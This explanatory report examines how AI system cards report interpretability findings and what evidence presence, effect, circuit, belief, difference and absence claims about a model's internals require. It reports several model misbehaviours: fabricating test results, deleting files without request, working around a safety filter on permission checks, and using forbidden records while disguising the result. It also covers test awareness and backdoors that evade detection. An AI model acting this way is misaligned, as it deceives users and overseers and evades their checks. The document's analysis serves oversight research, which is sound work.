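# Documenting and verifying findings about the internal mechanisms of released AI models

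## What model documentation contains and how researchers look inside a model

The AI company Anthropic published a *System Card* with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The *System Card* describes a coding session in which an early version of the model reported that one of two game strategies "wins decisively" in its test runs, although it had run no tests. It adds that the model's internal state, as it wrote those words, represented the result as made up.

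A customer who wonders whether a model makes up test results can give the released version a similar task and read its output. The customer can't check a statement about the model's internal state, because that state consists of numbers that the company computes and keeps on its own machines. This raises the questions of whether such a statement belongs in a document that accompanies a product, and who apart from the company could check it.

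Interpretability is the study of those numbers. A mechanism finding is a claim about what they represent or how they produce a behaviour. Such findings used to appear almost only in research papers, but in 2026 they became a regular part of the documents that Anthropic publishes with its models.

### From model cards to system cards

A group of researchers based mostly at Google proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018). They wanted developers to release every machine learning model with a record of one to two pages. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019, and later work usually dates the paper to that year. They worried that companies were using models in hiring, medicine and policing while saying very little about where those models fail. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition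 systems failed to detect her face, and her work with other researchers later showed disproportionate errors for darker-skinned women. These errors came to light only after the systems were in use. Mitchell and colleagues therefore wanted developers to report results separately for each group of people, and for combinations such as age and race together.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a model card with nine sections. Model details name the developer, version, date and type of model. Intended use lists the tasks the developer had in mind and those it advises against. Factors are the groups and conditions across which performance may vary, and metrics are the performance measures and any decision thresholds. The evaluation data and training data sections describe the data the developer used to test and train the model. Quantitative analyses give the results, and the last two sections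 cover ethical considerations and caveats.

Mitchell and colleagues allowed a model card to omit details of the training data if the developer could not provide them, and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. They also made interpretability optional, giving examples such as saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affected the output.

Many model cards never met even this modest standard. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *MetaGAI* that community platforms such as Hugging Face, a site where developers share their work, host more than two million models and datasets. They describe hand-written cards as often incomplete, especially in the sections on evaluation and limitations. Large companies have instead expanded their documentation, and Zhang and colleagues trace a development from model cards to "comprehensive System Cards", citing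 documents from OpenAI and Google. The contents list of Anthropic's September 2026 card runs to page 210, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from June, is more than 300 pages long.

The names "model card" and "system card" still overlap. Anthropic corrected "model card" to "system card" on one page of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Four days later, in the next entry in the list of corrections, it called an earlier document "the Opus 4.5 model card". The term "release document" covers both.

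Part of the growth comes from the wider range of things models do. Mitchell and colleagues wrote sample cards for a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments, which each do one task. The September 2026 card covers seven areas: the risks named in Anthropic's own safety policy, cyberattack skills, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts with tools over many steps, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's possible welfare, and general capabilities. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safety filters, so Anthropic audited the model's behaviour both without the filters and with them.

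A system card is also used inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 distinguishes the card from the company's periodic risk reports, which cover all its models at once. The card covers one new model and how it changes the latest overall risk assessment. Findings about internals support the part on alignment and take up a small share of the whole, about twenty pages in June and about four in September.

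### Who writes the cards and who reads them

The developer writes the card and does most of the testing. Anthropic states that it ran most evaluations in-house for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Outsiders also contribute passages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5 includes, word for word, the findings of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tested a version of the model before release. These findings concern behaviour, such as whether the model would sabotage safety research or refuse to help with it, and they include a warning that good results might reflect the model's ability to recognise a test.

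A card's text can change after publication. Anthropic published the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card on 9 June 2026, and on 25 June it changed the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document.

When model cards were still short, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) already pointed out in *Interactive Model Cards* that a card relies on the developer to report accurately, and that readers who want to probe further have to build their own analysis. They interviewed 30 people, ten of them experts in machine learning, language technology or ethics. One expert said that model cards look like the summary of an academic paper, and another complained of jargon. Mitchell and colleagues had hoped for a much wider readership, including engineers, policymakers and the people a model's decisions affect, who might use a card to seek redress.

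System cards can run to more than two hundred pages, and volunteers do some of the close reading. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviews the cards as they come out. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he explains that after reading so many he concentrates on what is new. The review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives the length of the June card as 319 pages and acknowledges skipping parts of it. Other reviewers examine a single card in detail. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* uses the company's published scores to follow one bias test across recent versions, where accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 88% to 81% to 72%. It adds that when Opus 4.8 gets such a question wrong, it almost always replies that the answer "cannot be determined".

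### Weights, activations, layers and snapshots

A language model is a very large calculation that predicts what comes next in a text. A person would finish "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the bag to" with "Anna", and a competent model gives that name the highest score. Interpretability researchers typically ask how the calculation produces such a result, and they have long used sentences of this pattern as a test case.

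A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same whatever text it processes. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer uses its own share of the weights and information from earlier tokens to compute a result, which it adds to the list. If the list *h* enters a layer and the layer computes *u*, then *h* + *u* leaves it.

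An activation is the list of numbers a model computes for one token at one layer. Activations exist only while the model runs, and they differ from sentence to sentence. Replacing "Anna" with "Maria" changes the activations from that name onwards but leaves the weights unchanged. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final word, "to", into a score for every possible next token. In the original sentence, "Anna" scores higher than "Tom". A model's internals are its weights and activations.

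Developers save copies of a model as training changes its weights. Each copy, called a snapshot, has its own weights and therefore its own activations. Anthropic evaluates the final snapshot unless it states otherwise. It states that the activations from the coding session with the invented test result came from an early snapshot, so they belong to a model that no customer has used.

### Open and closed weights

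Anyone who has a model's weights can record every activation and change any of them. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, and researchers with the right hardware can experiment on these open-weight models without asking permission. Developers usually publish only the final snapshot of the weights, without the earlier ones from training.

Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send and receive text through a paid service. Zhang and colleagues group the models in their experiments by whether the weights are released. They include both kinds from Google (the open Gemma and the closed Gemini) and OpenAI (the open GPT-OSS and the closed GPT-5.1).

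Claude is a closed model. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic sets a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and invites organisations in biomedicine and cybersecurity to apply for the Mythos version. Approved organisations get looser safeguards, but Anthropic keeps the weights. White-box access is permission to read and alter a model's internals, and an ordinary subscription to a closed model does not include it.

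### Tools for reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation as input. To build one for the name sentence, a researcher writes several hundred sentences of the same pattern, records the activation at the last word of each, and fits a formula to these examples. The formula should be positive when the right answer is the name mentioned first and negative when it is the other name. In the simplest probes, it is a weighted sum, *w* · *h* + *b*, where *h* is the activation and the examples determine *w* and *b*.

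The list *w* defines a direction in the space of possible activations. A feature is a direction or pattern that researchers link to a concept, such as "this name has already appeared". If a model has such a feature, the activation at the second "Tom" lies far along that direction, and the activation at "Anna" does not.

Researchers have to choose a concept before training a probe, but not before training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second network trained to approximate each activation as a sum of a few features from a large set, often many thousands. The sum is written *h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …, where each *d* is a feature's direction, each *a* is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest. At the second "Tom" they might find one feature for personal names and another for repeated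 words. Anthropic's readout of the invented test result came from a different tool, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation briefly in English.

Activation patching alters the model's calculation. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and on a version that ends "and Anna gave the bag to", where the answer is Tom. The researcher then copies one activation from the original run into the same place in the altered run. Suppose Anna's score minus Tom's is 3 in the original run and −3 in the altered run, and the copy raises the −3 to 1.5. The copied activation has then recovered 4.5 of the 6 points between the two runs, or three quarters.

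Steering adds a chosen vector to a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. The activation *h* becomes *h* + *cv*, where *v* is the vector and *c* sets the strength. For the name sentence, *v* could be the average activation on sentences whose answer is the first name minus the average on sentences whose answer is the other one. The researcher checks whether adding *v* shifts the model's choice towards the first name, and whether a negative *c* shifts it towards the other. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic built one of its vectors from just two prompts, one describing the AI as undergoing testing and one describing it as talking with a user. It then subtracted that vector while the model worked through test scenarios.

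A circuit is a set of model components that, according to researchers, together carry out a particular behaviour. For sentences like the one about Anna and Tom, researchers have proposed a circuit of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. In this proposed circuit, some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, others use that information to lower the score for "Tom", and others copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers identify such circuits largely by patching, in which they disturb one head at a time and record which disturbances change the answer.

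## Kinds of claim about a model's internals and the evidence each needs

Anthropic's statement about the invented test result could mean several things. It may mean only that the activations contained information that distinguishes invented results from real ones. It may also mean that this information influenced the model's next words, or that the model knew it was making the result up. These interpretations need different evidence, and an experiment can establish one while leaving the others open.

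Mechanism findings fall into six kinds:

- **Presence:** the activations contain certain information.
- **Effect:** changing an activation or component changes the model's behaviour.
- **Circuit:** a named set of components carries out a behaviour.
- **Belief:** the model "knows" or "believes" something.
- **Difference:** two models differ internally.
- **Absence:** the model has no mechanism of some harmful type.

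*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence for such claims. An observation shows that an activation and a behaviour occur together. An intervention shows that changing the activation changes the behaviour, on average over the tested prompts. A counterfactual shows what the model would have done on a particular prompt if the activation had been different. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the reported method supports. That figure depends on how the annotators understood verbs such as "encodes", and Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings.

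### Presence claims

A presence claim needs a probe that predicts the property on examples outside its training set. If the probe for sentences like the one about Anna and Tom is right on 98% of new examples, the activation contains information about the order of the names, or about something correlated with it.

That last possibility is the simplest way for a presence claim to be false. Suppose the researcher wrote sentences in which the right answer is a woman's name whenever it comes first and a man's name whenever it comes second. A probe that detects only gender would then look like a probe for order. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this problem in classifiers trained so that they did not use a certain concept. Probes for that concept still scored well, and scored better the more closely the concept was correlated with the classifier's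 actual task. A researcher can guard against this by using test sentences in which gender and order vary independently.

A presence claim can also be true but matter very little. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that activations can hold leftover information from earlier processing that later layers never read. For example, the activation at the last word may still carry the fact that Anna and Tom went to a shop. A probe could then recover "shop" almost perfectly, even if changing "shop" to "park" had no effect on the model's choice between the names.

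The word "represents" hides this distinction. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) says that, on the most straightforward reading, a model "represents" a property if a probe can predict it accurately. Joshi and colleagues are stricter. If a probe predicts from one layer whether a model will refuse a request, they accept that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there.

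To find out whether a model uses the information a probe finds in its activations, researchers alter that information and measure how the output changes. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of probing, describes studies that reached different conclusions. In one, researchers used a probe for singular and plural subjects to modify a language model's activations and concluded that probes can identify features the model uses. In another, researchers removed information from the activations and concluded that probes do not always identify such features. Both conclusions can be right, since a model may use only some of the information a probe finds.

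### Effect claims

An effect claim needs an intervention, and activation patching is the usual one. The patching effect of a component is the score after patching minus the score of the corrupted run, which is the run on the altered sentence. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write it in essentially this form:

Δ(*k*) = *F*(corrupted run with component *k* patched) − *F*(corrupted run)

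Here *F* is a score such as Anna's minus Tom's. Dividing Δ by the difference in *F* between the original and corrupted runs gives the share of the behaviour that the patch restores.

The direction of copying determines what activation patching tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that copying an activation from the original run into the corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the corrupted run into the original one tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Neither result implies the other. If the behaviour needs two components, patching only one into the corrupted run does not restore it, but disrupting either one destroys it. If either component is enough by itself, patching in either one restores the behaviour, and disrupting only one leaves it intact.

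An effect claim can most easily mislead when the intervention damages the model in general. A corrupted run often gives the wrong answer a high score. Any change that flattens the model's predictions will lower that score, so the gap between its score and the correct answer's moves in the expected direction. Researchers can check for this by looking at each answer's score separately and by repeating the intervention with a random vector of the same size.

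The choice of measure matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that adds 2 to an answer's raw score, which can raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They prefer the difference between raw scores and advise computing several measures.

An effect claim holds only for the kind of prompts tested, and patching finds only components that deal with whatever differs between the two prompts. Swapping the names will reveal components that track names but not those that work out that a name should come next, because a name comes next in both prompts. In the refusal example, Joshi and colleagues accept that intervening at a layer changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the layer is *the* refusal mechanism or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

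### Circuit claims

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues proposed the circuit for sentences like the one about Anna and Tom and set out three tests for a circuit claim. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit, and *F* the average score over many such sentences. To compute *F*(*C*), they replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that mention three unrelated names.

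**Faithfulness** is how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduces by itself. Wang and colleagues measure the shortfall, |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|, which should be small. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) instead gives the share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers:

*S*(*C*) = (*F*(*C*) − *F*(corrupted run)) / (*F*(*M*) − *F*(corrupted run))

**Completeness** means that the circuit includes everything the model uses for the task. If it does, removing any set *K* of the circuit's components from both the circuit and the model should affect them similarly, so |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every *K*.

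**Minimality** means that every component is needed. For each component *v*, there should be some set *K* of other components such that removing *v* makes a large difference once *K* is gone. This difference is |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*C* without *K* and *v*)|.

The circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads. It achieved 87% of the full model's performance, falling 0.46 short of the model's average score of 3.56. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that the whole model is perfectly faithful and complete, so such a figure should appear with the circuit's size. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of a behaviour with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

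A circuit claim is most easily false when the circuit reproduces the behaviour but the model also relies on something outside it. Faithfulness also depends on what the researcher puts in place of the removed parts. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test that kept 67 heads at the position where the model gives its answer. Replacing the other heads with averages over ordinary text reduced the margin in favour of the right answer from 1.13 to −0.79, eliminating the behaviour. Researchers therefore need to state the replacement values when they report a faithfulness figure.

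### A worked example with two components

In an invented model given the original sentence about Anna and Tom, Anna's score minus Tom's is 4.0. In the corrupted run, the sentence ends "and Maria gave the bag to", so nothing in it favors either name and the difference is 0.0. The researcher tests two components, A and B, and removes a component by replacing its activation with the one from the corrupted run.

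| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Original sentence, intact model | 4.0 |
| Corrupted run | 0.0 |
| Corrupted run with A patched in from the original | 3.0 |
| Original sentence, A removed | 3.5 |
| Original sentence, B removed | 4.0 |
| Original sentence, A and B both removed | 1.0 |
| Original sentence, everything except A removed | 3.0 |
| Original sentence, everything except B removed | 2.5 |
| Original sentence, everything except A and B removed | 3.0 |

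Normally A contributes 3.0 to the score, the rest of the model contributes 1.0, and B contributes nothing. When A is missing, B compensates by contributing 2.5.

The patching effect of A is 3.0 − 0.0 = 3.0, or three quarters of the gap. This supports the effect claim that, on sentences like this one, A's activation is sufficient to restore most of the preference for Anna. It also supports a presence claim, because the activation must carry some information about how the two sentences differ. It does not establish what that information is, which could be the name "Tom" or only the position of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues found both kinds of signal in GPT-2 small, and the position signal had the larger effect.

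Removing A causes a drop of only 4.0 − 3.5 = 0.5, so the experiment does not support the claim that the model needs A. A developer who switched off A to stop the behaviour would find that most of it remained. But a researcher who ran only the removal test might wrongly conclude that A hardly matters, even though A produces most of the behaviour in the intact model.

The claim that A is the circuit for this behaviour does well on faithfulness, with a share of 3.0 / 4.0 = 75%, but fails on completeness. If *K* contains just A, removing it leaves the circuit empty with a score of 0.0, while the model without A still scores 3.5. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses a shorter test that detects the same error by removing the whole circuit from the model and checking whether the behaviour remains.

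The circuit containing both A and B is still 75% faithful, but it is much more complete. When the researcher removes either component, the circuit and the model now differ by 1.0, which is the contribution of the rest of the model. B passes the minimality test only if the researcher removes A first, because dropping B from the circuit changes nothing while A is present but lowers its performance by 2.5 once A is gone. Lan and colleagues describe a simpler condition, under which removing any single component must make the circuit match the model less well. B would fail that condition, even though the model depends on B when A is missing.

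Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. When they removed all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the score dropped by only 5% because other heads copied the name instead. In another study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, such backup components made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, argue that patching one component at a time generally cannot show whether its effect would persist if another component changed, and they recommend changing both. They tested one link in a GPT-2 small circuit, between a head that suppresses the repeated name and a head that copies the remaining one. Changing the suppressing head altered the copying head's effect by a median of 2.62% of its usual size, so the effect largely persisted.

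### Belief claims

Companies often want to report what a model knew or believed, for example that it thought it was being tested but did not say so. A belief claim requires more evidence than a presence claim. The internal state should track the content of the supposed belief even when the wording and format change, and it should influence the model's choices in ways that fit that content.

Many claims about a model's beliefs start from the text of a natural language autoencoder (NLA). In an NLA, one model describes an activation in text, and a second model rebuilds the activation from that description. Researchers train both to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). They call the describing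 model "fundamentally a black box, non-mechanistic method". They cannot tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence, and they acknowledge that the describing model might infer things that the activation does not contain.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction score shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not that the text correctly describes what the activation does. An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports their claim. The researchers started a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for a small open-weight model on implausible statements. After training, it rebuilt activations nearly as well as an ordinary NLA, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible.

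*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that training ordinary NLAs makes their descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual statements from descriptions and found that removing a true one usually worsened the reconstruction more than removing a false one, though the trend was too noisy to check single statements. An NLA's description therefore weakly supports a presence claim and is a useful source of hypotheses, but an effect claim needs a separate intervention.

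Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran such an intervention on Claude Opus 4.6. They asked the model for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They then edited the NLA's text to describe a penalty for even numbers, rebuilt activations from the old and new texts, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it with a random vector. They take this as evidence that the NLA had captured the model's underlying belief about the reward. However, they note that the result depends on small details of the setup and does not seem to replicate on the public version of the service.

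Šekrst and Geld accept that the state is causally connected to the choice. But they point out that it could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, and that each of these would respond to the steering in the same way. They raise a similar objection about whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe this belief, so they changed things that should make it more or less likely. They compared test scenarios with real use, rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and steered the model towards and away from awareness of testing. The NLA's signs of awareness generally rose and fell as expected. The simplest alternative to the belief claim is that the state registers artificial wording or the format of a benchmark, which would produce much the same results.

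On this evidence, a release document can say that an internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, and that altering this state changes the model's behaviour. To claim more, researchers would need to show that the state works the same way on new kinds of prompts and affects little else. Joshi and colleagues ask for this kind of evidence before anyone goes from claiming they can steer something to claiming the model represents it.

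### Difference claims

A claim that two models differ internally is useful when it specifies a quantity, such as how strongly a feature for deception responds to a fixed set of prompts, and reports it for both models. Without a quantity, the claim is almost always true, because even two snapshots of one model differ in their weights, and it tells a reader very little.

A claim that two models differ internally is most easily false when the measuring tools differ and the models do not. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes a study in which researchers trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model. About a third of the features in the larger autoencoder were missing from the smaller one. A company that trained a separate autoencoder on each of two models and found that a third of the features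 had disappeared therefore could not attribute this to the models. Similarly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used different amounts of training and computing power to train NLAs for three Claude models, so they ask readers not to treat the results as a controlled comparison.

Using the same tool on both models removes this problem, but the tool may fit the model it was trained on better than the other. A sensible baseline is to train the tool twice on the same model and record how much the results differ. The difference between the two models should be clearly larger than this baseline and appear at more than one layer, since two models can carry the same information at different depths.

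### Absence claims

A release document that reports no sign of hidden goals claims, or at least implies, that the model has none. The evidence for such an absence claim is a search that found nothing, and the strength of that evidence depends on how often the same search would have found the mechanism if it had been there.

Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the mechanism exists, and let *d* be the detection rate, the probability that the search finds it if it does. Suppose for simplicity that the search never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that the mechanism exists anyway is:

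*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

If the probability that a model contains a mechanism is 20% before a search, finding nothing lowers it to about 2% when the search has a detection rate of 90%, but only to about 15% when the rate is 30%. A search that could never have found the mechanism leaves the probability at 20%. Readers can't tell these cases apart if the document omits the detection rate.

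A low detection rate often results from searching too little of the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 randomly chosen tokens in each response for signs that the model suspected a test. In a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the NLA found such signs less often than the model stated its suspicion openly. They attribute this to sampling, because the relevant passage was a small part of a response thousands of tokens long. If such a passage makes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens miss it about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). The actual detection rate was probably lower than this calculation suggests, since even tokens next to the passage often gave no sign of awareness.

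A search can also miss a concept by using the wrong layer or tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. The output of an NLA at one layer included the idea of exploiting these errors, while the output of an NLA at a later layer included particular habits that resulted from it, but never the idea itself. Sparse autoencoders also revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the concept that connected them.

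Removal tests can show no effect for another reason. In the worked example, removing B had no effect, although B could produce most of the behaviour by itself. Lin and Liu add that a removal may have no effect because the information is spread over many components, so the rest of the model still has it.

How researchers choose what to test also matters. Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was complete by removing random sets of heads and then whole groups of similar heads. The circuit appeared complete in both tests. They then built up sets one head at a time, always choosing the head that widened the gap between the circuit's score and the model's. With this method, they found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

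To support a claim that a type of mechanism is absent, researchers can plant mechanisms of that type in copies of the model and count how many the search finds. The resulting detection rate applies to mechanisms like the planted ones. A mechanism that arose during ordinary training may be harder to find, or may be of a type the tool cannot detect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other methods can find it in the activations, so an NLA search could miss the backdoor every time.

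## What companies now report about their models' internals

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, and it may leave its suspicion out of its written reasoning. In the September 2026 card on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it examines internals because of problems like this, and wants evidence about the model's intent that doesn't depend on the model reasoning honestly. Its approach has changed over the year, from mainly steering the model in February, to combining several tools over about thirty pages in April, to relying on text readouts alone in September.

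### Suppressing signs of a test in Claude Opus 4.6

In February, Anthropic tested how Claude Opus 4.6 behaves when researchers weaken its internal signs of being in a test. They built four steering vectors from contrasting prompts. Two contrasted prompts that described an evaluation with prompts that did not. A third contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one. The fourth contrasted an AI undergoing testing with an AI having a conversation, like the vector the company later used on Opus 4.8. They subtracted each vector at all layers while the model took safety tests, at a strength of about a tenth of a typical activation's size, because stronger steering made the output break down. As a control, they steered with vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

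The clearest results came from the automated behavioural audit, in which another AI model stages scenarios for the model under test and grades its conduct. Only the testing-versus-conversation vector made much difference. Suppressing that vector made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. It misbehaved more than the earlier models Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did without steering, but less than Sonnet 4.5 did. The largest increases were in helping users with misuse and following harmful instructions from the company deploying the model. Misconduct stayed near zero in separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Scores on biology questions did not change significantly either, so the experiment gave no sign that the model was hiding knowledge.

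This is an effect claim with a sensible control, but it is unclear what the result means for ordinary use. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real deployments than in the tests. Alternatively, it may recognise misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case the steering removed a defence that would also work against real misuse. The result also depended on the choice of vector. Two of the three weaker vectors also came from prompts about evaluation, so a researcher who had tried only those two would have reported almost no effect.

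The company also checked whether steering removed the awareness or only the model's mention of it. In the blackmail scenario, a text-readout tool described the activations at 50 random tokens from each response. A response counted as showing hidden awareness if even one description mentioned an evaluation. Steering nearly eliminated open mentions of testing, but hidden awareness remained fairly common. This rule is prone to false positives. If the tool wrongly mentioned an evaluation at 1% of tokens, independently each time, about 39% of responses would count as showing hidden awareness even if none did (1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39). The drop under steering is more informative than the remaining level because such errors should affect the steered and unsteered runs about equally.

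The same card compares the internals of Opus 4.6 at several stages of its training, so the comparison does not show how the model differs from its predecessors. Anthropic looked for the SAE features whose activity rose or fell most between snapshots and inspected the top ones by hand. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests. Features for AI in science fiction became less active on the blackmail and sabotage scenarios, which suggests that the model associated those scenarios less with fiction as training went on. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across many kinds of test, and Anthropic does not explain why. The company saw nothing particularly concerning, whereas the same method had revealed a dramatic rise in evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5. The figures show example texts and promoted tokens for each feature,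 which lets a reader judge whether its label fits, but they don't show how much its activity changed.

This card's most convincing explanation is of why Opus 4.6, during training, repeatedly worked out that the area in a geometry problem was 24 and then wrote 48, sometimes in apparent distress. Anthropic used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, to trace the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model read the problem. A text readout from the problem statement also gave 48 as the standard answer. The training data independently supported this explanation, because it contained the wrong answer and the model had been rewarded for writing 48. Anthropic's researchers could look up that error, but outsiders don't have the training data.

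### Monitoring and steering in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, so most readers of its April card could not even test the model's behaviour. The card's analysis of internals is much longer than the one in February's card. Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two thirds of the way through the model. It used a snapshot from post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and then used the SAE to monitor the rest of training.

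The researchers first listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour, distress and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly). An automated process generated contrasting examples for each concept and found the features that distinguished them. The researchers periodically sampled transcripts from training, recorded each feature's highest value in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if that value reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. A program based on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People then read the most worrying transcripts.

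The 99th percentile is a relative threshold. If new transcripts resemble the reference set, each feature flags about 1% of them whether serious misconduct is common or absent. Long transcripts also give a feature more chances to reach the threshold. The method is a good way to decide what to read first, but the number of flagged transcripts is a poor measure of how often the model misbehaves.

In one flagged episode, the model needed to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature that the researchers had labelled as guilt over moral wrongdoing was active while the model considered emptying the files. Anthropic worried that rewarding such episodes could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally. The company sometimes fixed training problems that the monitoring revealed, but it never used the feature values as a training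 signal. Training against a feature could teach a model to keep the behaviour without activating the feature, which would make the monitor useless.

The most thorough experiments in the April card concern destructive actions, such as deleting files that a user had not asked the model to delete. The researchers collected real cases from coding sessions inside the company, cut each transcript just before the action, and had the model continue from there many times. They then steered the model with vectors for emotions and personality traits. Vectors for peacefulness and relaxation made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and traits such as caution and perfectionism had the opposite effect.

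The researchers found a matching pattern without steering. Activity along the positive-emotion vectors was higher just before destructive actions than in similar transcripts in which the model stopped to think, and activity along the negative-emotion and caution vectors was lower. This observation is consistent with the steering results, and the two together are better evidence than either alone. The evidence is still limited because the researchers tried a large panel of vectors and highlighted the groups with reliable effects, and because they used an earlier version of the model in which destructive actions were more common.

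Steering also showed that a feature's label may not predict how the feature affects behavior. In one session, the model searched a running program's memory for login credentials that it did not have. Strengthening a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" strongly reduced the searching because the model began to refuse the task. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model pursued the task by ordinary means. In some other cases, moderate strengthening increased the misconduct and stronger steering suppressed it. A monitor therefore can't tell from a high value on this feature whether the model is about to act or refuse. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it.

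The April card also describes cases in which the tools seemed to disagree. In one, a safety filter had stopped the model from writing a setting that disables permission checks into a script. The model then wrote a version that let the user add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation were active as it wrote this version, though its text mentioned none of these. The text readouts, however, described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the model registered that it was getting round a check but did not consider this wrong. That is plausible, but one of the tools could also have misread the model's internal state, and Anthropic reports no experiment on this episode that would settle the question.

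In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer, and used it without telling the user. It also widened its margin of error to make the result look less suspicious. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the search was an accident. This narrow claim relies on the absence of a signal, and the card doesn't report how often the method would detect one if it were present. The later cover-up needs less interpretation, because the model wrote in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

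### How an NLA learns to describe activations

Many of these findings rely on text descriptions of a model's activations. Anthropic called the tool that produces them an "activation oracle" in February and an "activation verbalizer" in April. Its September card refers to an NLA, a two-part system in which the verbalizer produces the descriptions.

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. Training then repeats the following steps over a large number of activations:

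1. The describing model receives an activation *h* and writes a short text about it.
2. The rebuilding model receives only that text and produces a new list of numbers, *ĥ*.
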